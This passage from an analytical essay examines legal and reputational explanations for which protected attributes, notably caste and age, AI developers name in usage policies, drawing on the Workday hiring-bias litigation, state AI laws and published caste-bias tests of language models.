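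Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not shown that Workday meant to discriminate. His disparate-impact claims survived. Such claims allege that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to, and the defendant can still win by justifying the practice. Lin was ruling only on whether the complaint could proceed, so she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

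Age has become the largest part of the case. In May 2025 Lin provisionally approved an opt-in collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley had to meet as a low bar. In July 2025 she extended the group to people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined.

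The age claims are also legally vulnerable. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Workday cited decisions to that effect by the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, two federal appeals courts. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. Heather Bussing, a writer on employment law, thought it weak, noting in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts and the EEOC had read the statute the other way for decades. In July Lin refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California (Morse 2026, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*). A later appeal could still end the age claims.

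In March 2026 Lin dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, because the complaint did not allege that the software could detect either illness. In June she let the plaintiffs argue that the software relied on "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that the June ruling also allowed applicants outside California to sue under the state's anti-discrimination law, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. The same reasoning could let applicants anywhere sue OpenAI, Anthropic or Google under California law, if they could first show that the company had taken part in the discrimination.

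In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Their experts' figures, as lawyers at the firm Duane Morris describe them in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, put the rejections of Black applicants more than 18 standard deviations above the expected number and those of women more than 15. These figures measure how unlikely chance is as an explanation, and they don't give the size of the disparity. In a simple version of the test,

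standard deviations = (actual rejections − expected rejections) / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of applications from the group and p is the rejection rate expected without any disparity. Suppose that p is 90 per cent. With 10,000 applications, 18 standard deviations means 540 extra rejections, or 5.4 percentage points. With a million applications it means 5,400 extra rejections, which is only about half a percentage point. A result of 18 standard deviations all but rules out chance in both cases, but the harm to each applicant is ten times greater in the smaller group.

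Workday opposed the class on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each switches on and configures the features itself, and that recruiters make the decisions. It contends that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contains no ages. Age therefore has the most claimants but little statistical support so far. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and Lin has not yet ruled on this.

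The case does not show that a company such as Anthropic would be liable for what its customers do. Workday designed its features to assess job applicants, while Claude is a general model that a customer must instruct. An employer who writes the criteria and asks Claude to apply them has delegated less than one who buys a finished screening tool. If a software firm builds that tool on Claude, the firm is a more obvious agent than Anthropic. But Lin's test depends on the function the employer delegates, so a developer that marketed its own hiring agent would be much closer to Workday's position. Adam Brown of Duane Morris expects that if the plaintiffs win, lawyers will turn their attention from individual employers to centralised AI products.

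### Enforcement and state law in late 2026

Private plaintiffs now matter more than federal regulators in disparate-impact cases. The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in his case against Workday, but in 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against federal agencies' use of disparate-impact theory. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or bind a private plaintiff, and the Workday plaintiffs still rely on the theory, as the law firm Duane Morris notes. The order reduces the risk of a federal investigation much more than the risk of a class action.

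States and cities have added rules, mostly for employers. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment, effective 1 January 2026 according to AI Law Tracker. New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools carries penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Employers there therefore have more reason to demand assurances from their vendors.

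Colorado has moved in the other direction. In May 2026 its legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before it took effect. That act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the new law drops this duty, along with the annual impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, developers must instead tell business customers what a decision-making system is for, how they should not use it, what kinds of data trained it and what its limitations are. Those businesses must notify the people affected and, after an unfavourable decision, explain it within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable.

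Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the new AI law yet. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement of its replacement is also suspended. A federal court ordered the suspension for a specified period at the parties' joint request. Colorado's older anti-discrimination statutes are separate from the AI law, so applicants can still sue under them.

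### How a usage policy moves risk onto customers

A usage policy makes the customer promise not to discriminate. If the customer breaks that promise, the developer can tell a court that it had forbidden the conduct, which helps rebut a claim that the developer intended the discrimination. But the policy does not bind a rejected job applicant, who never agreed to it and can sue anyone the anti-discrimination statutes cover.

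For high-risk uses such as screening candidates or setting loan terms, Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review each recommendation, with authority to change it. That person "remains responsible" for what the business decides. The rule can protect applicants from a model's mistakes, but it also lets Anthropic argue, as Workday does, that a human made the decision. A plaintiff could use Lin's reasoning to reply that if the reviewer approves hundreds of rejections an hour without reading the applications, the employer has in practice delegated the choice to the software, whatever the contract requires.

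Colorado gives usage policies a more direct legal effect. Its new law excludes a general-purpose language model only if nobody has configured or marketed it for consequential decisions, such as those on hiring, housing or lending, and its acceptable use policy prohibits that use. Anthropic's policy permits such decisions subject to human review and disclosure, so its models may not qualify, although the attorney general's rules could clarify this. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that the law voids any contract term that indemnifies a company for its own discrimination through a covered system, so a developer could not pass that liability on to its customers.

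None of this requires the developer to name an attribute. Colorado's exclusion depends on which decisions the policy prohibits, and the human-review rule applies whatever characteristic is at stake. Anthropic separately forbids customers to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", so an employer that uses Claude to unlawfully reject older workers breaks that clause even though the discrimination clause omits age. Naming attributes matters most where no statute applies, such as when a very small employer discriminates.

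### The roommate advertisements

In OpenAI's two examples about a roommate in Brooklyn, the assistant leaves out "No white people" but agrees to exclude parents. The pair is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in OpenAI's documents. OpenAI's notes on the two updates since October 2025 mention no change to the pair, but that doesn't prove both examples are still there unchanged.

The text of the Fair Housing Act, the main federal statute on housing discrimination, treats the two requests alike. The Act covers race and, since 1988, familial status, which mainly means living with a child under 18. It forbids anyone to make, print or publish an advertisement for a dwelling that states a preference on either ground. Familial status doesn't cover parents whose children have grown up, but a landlord who advertised "No parents" would plainly be discouraging families with young children.

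The law treats shared homes differently. In the leading case, fair-housing groups in California sued Roommate.com, a roommate-matching website that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site for questions it had written itself. In 2012 the same court still ruled for the site, holding that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate. It reasoned partly that the government has little business regulating whom people live with. A chatbot developer might likewise lose Section 230 immunity and still escape liability.

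The 2012 ruling does not distinguish between race and children. Brooklyn is outside the Ninth Circuit, so a court there could follow the ruling, in which case neither advertisement would violate the Fair Housing Act, or reject it, in which case both probably would. Stricter state or city law might also apply.

Older federal law does separate the two. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in contracts and in the sale or rental of property, and it protects white people as well as Black people, but it does not mention families. Someone turned away from a flat for being white could try to sue under it, although the Ninth Circuit's reasons for exempting roommates might also persuade a court here. In either case the natural defendant is the person seeking a roommate, but a court might find that OpenAI had helped to "make" the advertisement.

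The law therefore explains only a small part of the difference. If OpenAI had followed the Fair Housing Act, the assistant would refuse both requests or neither. The 1866 act supports the distinction, but a drafter would need to know housing law well to rely on it. A simpler explanation is that most people see a racial bar as contemptuous and a wish to live without children as a preference about noise and space. A screenshot of the racial advertisement would also embarrass OpenAI far more. The choice of white people as the excluded group fits American civil-rights law, which protects majorities and minorities alike, and would help answer critics who accuse AI companies of tolerating hostility to white people. A history of persecution explains that choice less well.

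### Scandals and what they cost

An AI developer's reputation can suffer even if nobody sues. OpenAI says its Model Spec is partly meant to reduce reputational risk, and several developers have been through scandals without losing a discrimination case.

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day and apologised.

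Google's Gemini caused a different kind of scandal in February 2024. When users asked for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers or America's founders, it showed people of various races, and critics accused Google of bias against white people. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on 22 February and began restoring the feature only in late August. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 4 per cent on 26 February. Journalists linked the fall to Gemini, but it may have had other causes.

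In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI deleted posts, changed the system's instructions and apologised. The scandal did not stop xAI from winning a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The department announced it less than a week after the posts, alongside similar contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The offence in these cases concerned race, religion or ethnicity. These are famous examples, not a representative sample, but it is hard to think of a comparable scandal over a model's abuse of old people. That could help explain why a developer worried about publicity might leave age off its list. The Gemini affair also shows that a scandal can have little to do with the law. Google lost the use of a feature for six months, although it had not denied anyone a job or a home and Gemini had not insulted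 anyone in words.

### Attributes ranked by legal exposure

The ranking below weights pending claims against software vendors more heavily than the number of statutes covering an attribute, because a class action is better evidence of legal risk than an unused right to sue. It is a judgement about federal law as of late 2026, and a ruling for Workday next year would change it. "Fields" means hiring, housing, credit and public accommodations.

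| Exposure | Attribute | Fields with express federal protection | Claimed in *Mobley* | Anthropic's discrimination clause | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Race | All four | Yes | Named | Named |
| High | Sex | Hiring, housing, credit | Yes | Named | Named |
| High | Disability | Hiring, housing, public accommodations | Yes | Named | Named |
| High | Age | Hiring, credit | Yes | Not named | Not named |
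| Medium | Religion | All four | No | Named | Named |
| Medium | National origin | All four | No | Named | Arguable |
| Low | Genetic information | Hiring | No | Not named | Not named |
| Low | Military service | Hiring | No | Not named | Not named |
| Low | Children in the household | Housing | No | Not named | Not named |
| Low | Marital status | Credit | No | Not named | Not named |
| Lowest | Caste | None | No | Named | Named |
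| Lowest | Language, political opinion | None | No | Not named | Not named |

Race comes first because it is protected in every field and plaintiffs can also sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1866. They must prove intent under that act, but it doesn't cap damages, whereas Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per plaintiff even against the largest employers. Age could fall to the medium level if the Ninth Circuit sides with Workday on disparate impact.

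The lists mostly match the ranking. Both developers name race, sex, disability and religion, and neither names genetic information or military service, which is a protected status for veterans and reservists at work. Few plaintiffs have reason to sue a developer over either. A model can't discriminate on genetic data that an employer never collects, though a CV can easily reveal military service.

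Age and caste do not fit the legal-risk explanation. Anthropic's current policy is dated 12 November 2026, two days after Workday tried to break up a collective of more than 15,000 older applicants. The policy treats screening job candidates as a high-risk use, so Anthropic had hiring in mind, yet its discrimination clause names caste and omits age. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid seeming to forbid lawful distinctions by age, such as in insurance prices or the minimum age for buying alcohol. It may also have relied on the clause that requires customers to obey the law, which already covers age.

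If that clause is enough for age, it is also enough for race and sex, so a lawyer concerned only with liability would hardly need a list of attributes. OpenAI's usage policy, which has no such list, is closer to what that lawyer would write.

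## Why do the lists name caste and other categories with little US legal protection?

Caste is the hardest entry to explain by legal risk, because no US federal statute names it. India's size as a market, Indian law, campaigns by Dalits and the example of social media companies all explain its inclusion better than American lawsuits do. The most direct evidence is for the example of social media companies. Several of these factors can also be counted as risks, but the risk explanation then rules out much less.

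### Caste in American, international and Indian law

Families maintain caste by marrying within their own group, as Naik, Kar and colleagues explain in *Sima AIunty* (2026). In a 2012 survey, only about 5 per cent of Indian marriages were between people of different castes. The classical scheme has four tiers: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (merchants) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom others used to call untouchables, are outside and below it. Surnames often signal caste, so an employer or a language model can discriminate by caste even when no one mentions it.

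In the United States, only local laws explicitly protect caste. In February 2023, Seattle became the first American city to add caste to its anti-discrimination law, and Fresno, California, followed that September. California's legislature passed SB 403, which would have defined "ancestry" in the state's civil-rights laws to include caste. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2023 because he thought existing categories already covered caste.

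California's civil-rights agency had already acted on the same view. In 2020 it sued the networking company Cisco over a Dalit engineer's complaint that two higher-caste managers had held back his pay and career. In 2023 the agency dropped the managers from the case but kept its claim against Cisco, which denied discriminating. A federal claim is also conceivable, because the Supreme Court held in *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987) that the Civil Rights Act of 1866 covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, and people inherit their caste.

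If Newsom is right, caste has more legal protection than the wording of the statutes suggests. But a lawyer who thinks that ancestry and national origin already cover caste has little reason to give it one of eight places on a list. The Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, also opposed SB 403 because it thought such laws single out Hindus and Indian Americans for suspicion, and a company that names caste can expect the same complaint.

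The UN convention against racial discrimination, adopted in 1965, covers distinctions based on race, colour, descent, and national or ethnic origin. In General Recommendation 29 (2002), the committee that monitors the convention interpreted "descent" to include caste and similar systems of inherited status, a reading that India's government rejects. The United States ratified the convention in 1994 but declared that people could not enforce it directly in American courts, so it adds almost nothing to a developer's legal exposure there. Anthropic and OpenAI write only "caste", whereas a drafter working from the convention would probably have written "descent", which also covers groups such as the Burakumin, descendants of outcasts in Japan.

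India's constitution forbids caste discrimination and abolishes untouchability, and a 1989 act makes it a crime to humiliate Dalits in public because of their caste. The penal code also punishes promoting enmity between groups on grounds that include religion, race, place of birth, language and caste. A company with Indian users therefore has a legal reason to filter caste hatred. But the penal code also gives it a reason to name language and place of birth, and neither developer does. Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) notes that India has no binding requirement for developers to audit their models for caste bias.

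### Why a developer might name caste

Christopher reports in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called India the company's second-largest market in August 2025. Naik and colleagues point out that India is also Claude's second-largest market. Companies with that many Indian customers would want to avoid a caste scandal. The same reasoning applies to Google, which also has a large Indian business, but its content filter lists no attributes.

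Dalit groups and their allies have also put pressure on American technology companies. Equality Labs, a Dalit civil-rights organisation in the United States, campaigned for both the Seattle law and SB 403. In 2022 Google cancelled a talk by its founder, Thenmozhi Soundararajan, after some employees objected, and the manager who had invited her resigned. Google therefore faced pressure from employees on both sides. *ABLEIST* (2025), a paper on hiring bias, supports the campaigners' grievance. It describes caste discrimination as pervasive in hiring, including in the United States.

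The best evidence for a legal motive comes from Apple and IBM, which both added caste to their general rules on employee conduct after California sued Cisco in 2020. One lawsuit may have been enough to prompt the change, even without a statute that named caste. But those rules cover a company's own managers, and a Dalit employee can sue the company if a manager discriminates. A usage policy covers customers, and if they discriminate by caste, the developer is much less likely to face a claim.

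Social media companies named caste before AI developers did. Facebook and YouTube both had it in their hate-speech rules by 2019, before general-purpose chatbots existed. One AI developer's list, Inflection's, can be traced to social media rules with some confidence. Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, had a safety page that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama collected on 8 January 2024. On that page, the company told Pi never to discriminate on any of eleven grounds, including caste, age, disability and immigration status.

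Inflection's list is alphabetical, except that immigration status comes between race and religion, and gender comes where "sex" would belong. YouTube's list had the same attributes in the same order, but with "sex/gender" where Inflection's has "gender". Two companies are unlikely to have arrived at this order separately, so Inflection almost certainly copied its list, including caste, from YouTube's or from a copy of it.

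The order of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists contains no such clue. Anthropic added caste to its list after January 2024, when it could have used several other companies' lists as a model. OpenAI's documentation includes caste in its definition of hate but does not explain why.

The remaining possible explanation is that developers listed caste because of documented harm. Violence against Dalits and their exclusion have long been well documented, and any drafter could have known about them. Most of the evidence that language models discriminate by caste came after Inflection's list. The tests described below date from 2025 and 2026, so they cannot have prompted that list, but they could explain why a developer would keep caste on a list today.

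### How language models treat caste

Dhiraj Singha, a Dalit sociologist, asked ChatGPT in 2025 to improve the English in his applications for research fellowships. It also gave him the surname Sharma, which signals a privileged caste. Christopher reports the incident in an investigation for *MIT Technology Review* that tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, and the video generator Sora. GPT-5 gave the stereotyped answer for about three-quarters of 105 test sentences, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *India ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta*. *Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three of Sora's first ten images for "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals, but ten images are too few to establish a rate.

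Other researchers had found other forms of caste bias. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 over-represented dominant castes and that repeated prompting barely changed this. The models tested in *DECASTE* showed more bias in comparisons between Dalits or Shudras and dominant castes.

A small audit for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate tested Grok, Gemini and Claude with the same prompts. All three chose dominant-caste surnames for "the most intelligent engineer". When asked who does manual scavenging, the outlawed practice of clearing human waste by hand, Grok answered with the surname Valmiki, which belongs to communities forced into that work. Gemini and Claude sometimes deleted the word "Dalit" from a professional biography, though the person described had chosen to include it. Treating caste as a sensitive subject may therefore not help, since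 a model that avoids the word also erases the person's own description. The audit does not state how many prompts it used, so its examples show only that such answers occur.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with about 45,000 prompts on seven models. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" with one of several caste names. The models refused 8.7 per cent of the caste prompts with a negative description and only 1.0 per cent of those with a positive one. When they answered, they almost always chose the caste that the stereotype predicts. Calling Brahmins pure expresses the same ranking as calling a Dalit group polluted, but the models were more willing to do it. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a company with a commercial interest in showing that ordinary bias tests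 miss problems.

In a different test, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, asked 11 models questions that the context could not answer, such as which of two people was a criminal. The correct reply was "unknown". In one version the prompt stated each person's group, and in the other it only hinted at the group through a cue, such as wearing the sacred thread of Brahmins. Their bias score for these questions simplifies to

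bias = (s − a) / n

where s is the number of answers that fit the stereotype, a is the number that go against it and n is the number of all answers, including "unknown". A score of 0 means no lean in either direction, and 1 means that every answer was stereotyped.

For the eight models with publicly downloadable weights, the average score with hints was 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for economic status, 0.30 for age and 0.11 for religion. Five worked examples in the prompt brought the scores for most characteristics close to zero but left caste at 0.23. These results are some evidence that caste deserves special attention, but the score for caste may be too high. The only cue for a Dalit was the phrase "is outcast", and a model might link "outcast" with crime or poverty because of the word's ordinary English meaning rather than any association with caste.

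If developers had chosen attributes by how strongly models stereotype them, these results would also be a reason to list economic status and age ahead of religion. Anthropic's discrimination clause and OpenAI's classifier both include religion but omit economic status and age.

Naik and colleagues tested how models treat caste in the choice of a spouse, a decision in which it openly matters. They took 200 anonymised profiles from the Indian matrimonial website Shaadi.com and gave each one every combination of five castes and five income levels, making 5,000 versions. Five models then rated the candidates from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. On average, the models rated matches within a caste up to about 30 per cent higher than matches across castes, and they penalised Dalits further.

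The models were prompted to judge from the viewpoint of someone "from a traditional family". A low rating for social acceptance might therefore accurately predict what relatives would think, and a model that predicted universal approval would mislead the user. The result is still worrying if a matchmaking service turns such ratings into recommendations, because the service would then help enforce the predicted prejudice. But the result does not show that the models would rank people by caste without being asked to take that viewpoint.

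### Does naming caste go with less bias?

The study by Vedula and colleagues includes models from two developers that name caste and models from Google, whose content filter does not. The table gives their caste scores on questions whose only correct answer is "unknown". The fairness instruction was not to rely on stereotypes, and the reasoning instruction was to think step by step.

| Model | Where its developer names caste | Fairness instruction, caste stated | Fairness instruction, caste hinted | Reasoning instruction, caste stated | Reasoning instruction, caste hinted |
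|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | Usage policy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | Content classifier | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | Content classifier | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | Not in its content filter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Google's Gemini does at least as well as the other models in every column. Without either instruction, Gemini scored 0.15 and Claude 0.23 when the prompt hinted at caste. OpenAI's two models differ greatly, so something other than the company's attribute list must explain the difference.

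The comparison between Gemini and Claude is too small to rank them. The researchers put only 600 questions to each closed model, which would leave about 50 on caste in each version. On 50 questions, the gap between 0.15 and 0.23 is a net difference of four answers. The matchmaking study points the other way, since Naik and colleagues found the steepest caste hierarchy in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a somewhat weaker one in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Google is also an imperfect example of a company that does not name caste, because it owns YouTube.

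Kumar and colleagues measured how often models refused prompts about different attributes. For race, which both OpenAI and Anthropic name, the models refused 13.6 per cent of negative prompts and 3.4 per cent of positive ones. For political affiliation, which neither names in its general list, the rates were almost the same, at 13.5 and 3.5 per cent. The models protected caste less than either. These averages include models from other companies, but they give no sign that naming an attribute makes models protect it more.

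There is no strong reason to expect that naming caste would make a model less biased. Neither Anthropic's usage policy nor OpenAI's classifier changes what a model has learned from its training data, such as an association between engineers and Brahmins. A developer could name caste sincerely and still have a biased model, so the tests show that naming caste has not solved the problem, but not whether the developers care about it.

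### Immigration status, disease and appearance

Caste is one of several attributes that some developers list even though federal law gives them little or no explicit protection. The others appear on fewer lists, and American law protects some of them more than people often assume.

| Category | Developer that names it | Main US protection |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration status | Inflection (2024) | Federal hiring law, in part; California, Washington State and New York City |
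| Disease | Cohere (2024) | Federal disability law, if the disease is serious or lasting |
| Personal appearance and body size | Microsoft, content classifier | Michigan (height and weight); New York City (height and weight); Washington, DC (personal appearance) |

Of the three, immigration status is the most likely to cost a technology company money. Federal law forbids most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and some permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Facebook agreed in 2021 to pay up to $14.25 million, and Apple agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million, to settle government claims that they had favoured foreign workers on visas for certain jobs. No AI developer has paid anything comparable over caste. A list based on legal risk would name immigration status before caste, but Anthropic and OpenAI do the reverse.

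Both companies may think that nationality or national origin covers enough of immigration status. They may also want to avoid forbidding lawful checks, since employers have to verify that new workers have permission to work. Reputational risk could be another reason to leave the category out, because immigration divides American voters and a rule protecting people without legal status would invite political attack. Copying from YouTube explains Inflection's entry better than any of these reasons.

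Disease barely counts as a category with little US legal protection. The Supreme Court held in *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998) that HIV infection can be a disability even before symptoms appear, and Congress widened the definition of disability in 2008. Cohere's list of January 2024 names both disability and disease. Legally, "disease" adds little to "disability" beyond short illnesses that federal law does not treat as disabilities. A drafter concerned about hatred would have more reason to include it, because people blame and shun the sick during epidemics whether or not an illness is disabling. Cohere may also have adapted Facebook's rules, which protect people with a "serious disease". Either concern about harm or copying could explain the entry, and Cohere's wording does not show which.

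Appearance and body size have the weakest legal basis. Most federal appeals courts do not treat obesity as a disability unless an underlying disorder causes it, and only a few states and cities protect weight directly. But in Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, the state supreme court ruled in 2019 that obesity counts as an impairment under the state's anti-discrimination law. Local law could have played a part in Microsoft's list, but a simpler explanation is that its classifier's hate category also covers harassment and bullying, and bullies often pick on people's looks. OpenAI's classifier can flag insults about weight as harassment rather than hate.

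Anthropic also protects people from this kind of abuse without treating body size as a protected attribute. Its policy bans users from shaming, ranking or criticising people's bodies for their size or shape, and lists this ban beside the rules on self-harm and eating disorders. The harm such content does to people who read it explains that placement well. The rule doesn't cover an employer who turns down heavy applicants.

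### What a broader account of risk costs

The risk explanation could still hold, because a global company faces risks outside American courts. OpenAI has millions of Indian users, Indian law punishes caste hatred, and Christopher's investigation shows how easily caste bias becomes international news. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI name caste because the combined legal, commercial and reputational risk of ignoring it is high. This is a reasonable account of how a large company makes decisions, and the evidence on caste doesn't contradict it.

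The risk explanation is hard to contradict once it includes foreign law and scandals. India's penal code then gives developers a reason to name language, and complaints about political bias give them a reason to name political views. *Mobley* gives them a reason to name age. A defender could answer that naming these attributes would also carry risks, such as offending insurers or angering one political party, but so does naming caste, which the Hindu American Foundation did not want in California's statutes. If risk can explain both naming an attribute and leaving it out, it doesn't predict which attributes the lists will name.

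A calculation with invented figures shows the cost. Take five attributes: caste, age, language, political opinion and body size. Suppose that a narrow theory, based only on American lawsuits, gives age an 80 per cent chance of appearing on a list and each of the others 10 per cent. A broad theory finds some law, market or scandal behind all five and gives each of them 60 per cent. Anthropic's discrimination clause names caste and omits the other four. If the choices are independent, the probability of that result is

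narrow theory: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.015

broad theory: 0.6 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.015

The broad theory predicts caste six times better than the narrow one, but its worse predictions for the four omissions cancel that advantage. A defender could change the result by raising the probability for caste and lowering it for the rest. The defender would need independent grounds for doing so, such as estimates of what each omission would cost in each country, because figures adjusted to fit the list would only restate it.

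The defender can make the account testable by specifying the relevant markets in advance. If developers name caste because of Indian business, those with many Indian users should name it and those without should not. Cohere fits, since it designed its product for businesses and did not name caste in 2024. Inflection named caste, but apparently because YouTube had. Google has many Indian users and does not name caste in its content filter, but that filter doesn't name race either, so the omission is weak evidence about caste in particular.

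## Were the lists reasoned out or copied?

A company can publish a list of protected attributes without anyone there deciding that those attributes matter. A drafter who adapts a competitor's rule also adopts its writer's choices, which may rest on legal advice, a moral argument or another borrowed text. Several AI safety documents contain wording that their writers almost certainly copied, some of it apparently from US employment law, but the evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI is weaker.

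Borrowing is common among AI developers. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the rules of 30 developers and noted that more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face use Meta's Llama 2 licence, including its restrictions. Companies that write their own terms differ more. Klyman found 127 distinct prohibitions across the 30 policies, with 69 in Anthropic's and 46 in OpenAI's. A company with 69 prohibitions did not copy its whole policy from a competitor, but it could still have copied its list of protected attributes, which is only a few words long.

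### The social media lists

Social media companies had to decide which groups to protect long before chatbots existed. The legal scholar Kate Klonick studied internal Facebook documents and interviewed employees to learn how, as the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts. Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, concluded that lawyers "trained and acculturated in American free speech norms" oversaw the rules, as quoted in the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Free Speech in the Digital Age* (2020). American legal thinking therefore shaped these rules even though the companies had little reason to fear lawsuits. The First Amendment binds only the government, and Section 230 protected the companies from most claims over users' posts.

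Klonick's finding explains the companies' tolerance of offensive speech better than it explains their lists. American free-speech law has no list of protected groups, and a lawyer who followed it strictly would not have written a hate-speech rule.

Facebook's list became public in June 2017, when *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) reported on leaked training documents. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Censor Rules Don’t Protect ‘Subset’ Groups From Hate Speech* gives the categories as race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. Moderators protected a group defined by two traits only if both traits were on the list. White men qualified through race and sex, but Black children did not because, as ProPublica later summarised the rule, age was not a protected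 category. Moderators also left up a post in which a Louisiana congressman called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims.

Whoever wrote the two-trait rule had thought carefully about how to apply the list, but that doesn't show that the categories on it were chosen carefully. Hardly anyone who started by asking who is harmed or persecuted would protect white men and leave out Black children.

Facebook's categories resemble those in an American hate-crime statute rather than an employment statute. The Hate Crimes Prevention Act of 2009 lets federal prosecutors bring charges over violence motivated by race, colour, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, gender identity or disability. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later built Llama Guard, a model that checks a chatbot's prompts and answers for unsafe content. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the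 same eight categories as examples of the "sensitive personal characteristics" the model should protect.

| Attribute | Hate Crimes Prevention Act | Facebook, 2017 | Llama Guard, 2023 | Cohere, January 2024 | Anthropic, January 2024 | OpenAI classifier | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
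| Ethnicity | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National origin or nationality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex or gender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
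| Disease | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Age | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Caste | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The main federal hate-crime law omits age, although age is prominent in federal employment law. A drafter who used the hate-crime law as a model would have left age out, which changes how much can be inferred from its absence in OpenAI's classifier. Anthropic's clause covers discrimination, so employment law remains the better comparison for it.

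Meta's researchers departed from Facebook's rules by including colour, a standard term in American statutes that Facebook's list lacked, and by leaving out ethnicity and disease. They describe their categories as a sample that covers "potential legal and policy risks", because the industry has no single standard. The act itself creates no legal risk for Meta, however, since it punishes people who commit violence and not companies whose models write insults.

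Cohere's January 2024 list is closer to those of social media companies. Nine of its ten attributes, including the unusual pairing of disability with disease, are in Facebook's 2017 categories, and the tenth is age. Twitter's rule on hateful conduct had the same ten before the company added caste, so it is a more likely source. Inflection's list remains the clearest case of copying, because it matches YouTube's even in its odd order. But YouTube's rule also named veterans and the victims of major violent events. Inflection named neither, so someone there probably shortened the list before publishing it.

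People can carry rules between companies as well. Dave Willner, who led Facebook's content policy team in its early years, ran trust and safety at OpenAI from February 2022 to July 2023. OpenAI released its content classifier while he was there, in August 2022. Facebook is therefore a plausible influence on OpenAI's list, but there is no public evidence of who wrote it.

### How a government list entered AI research

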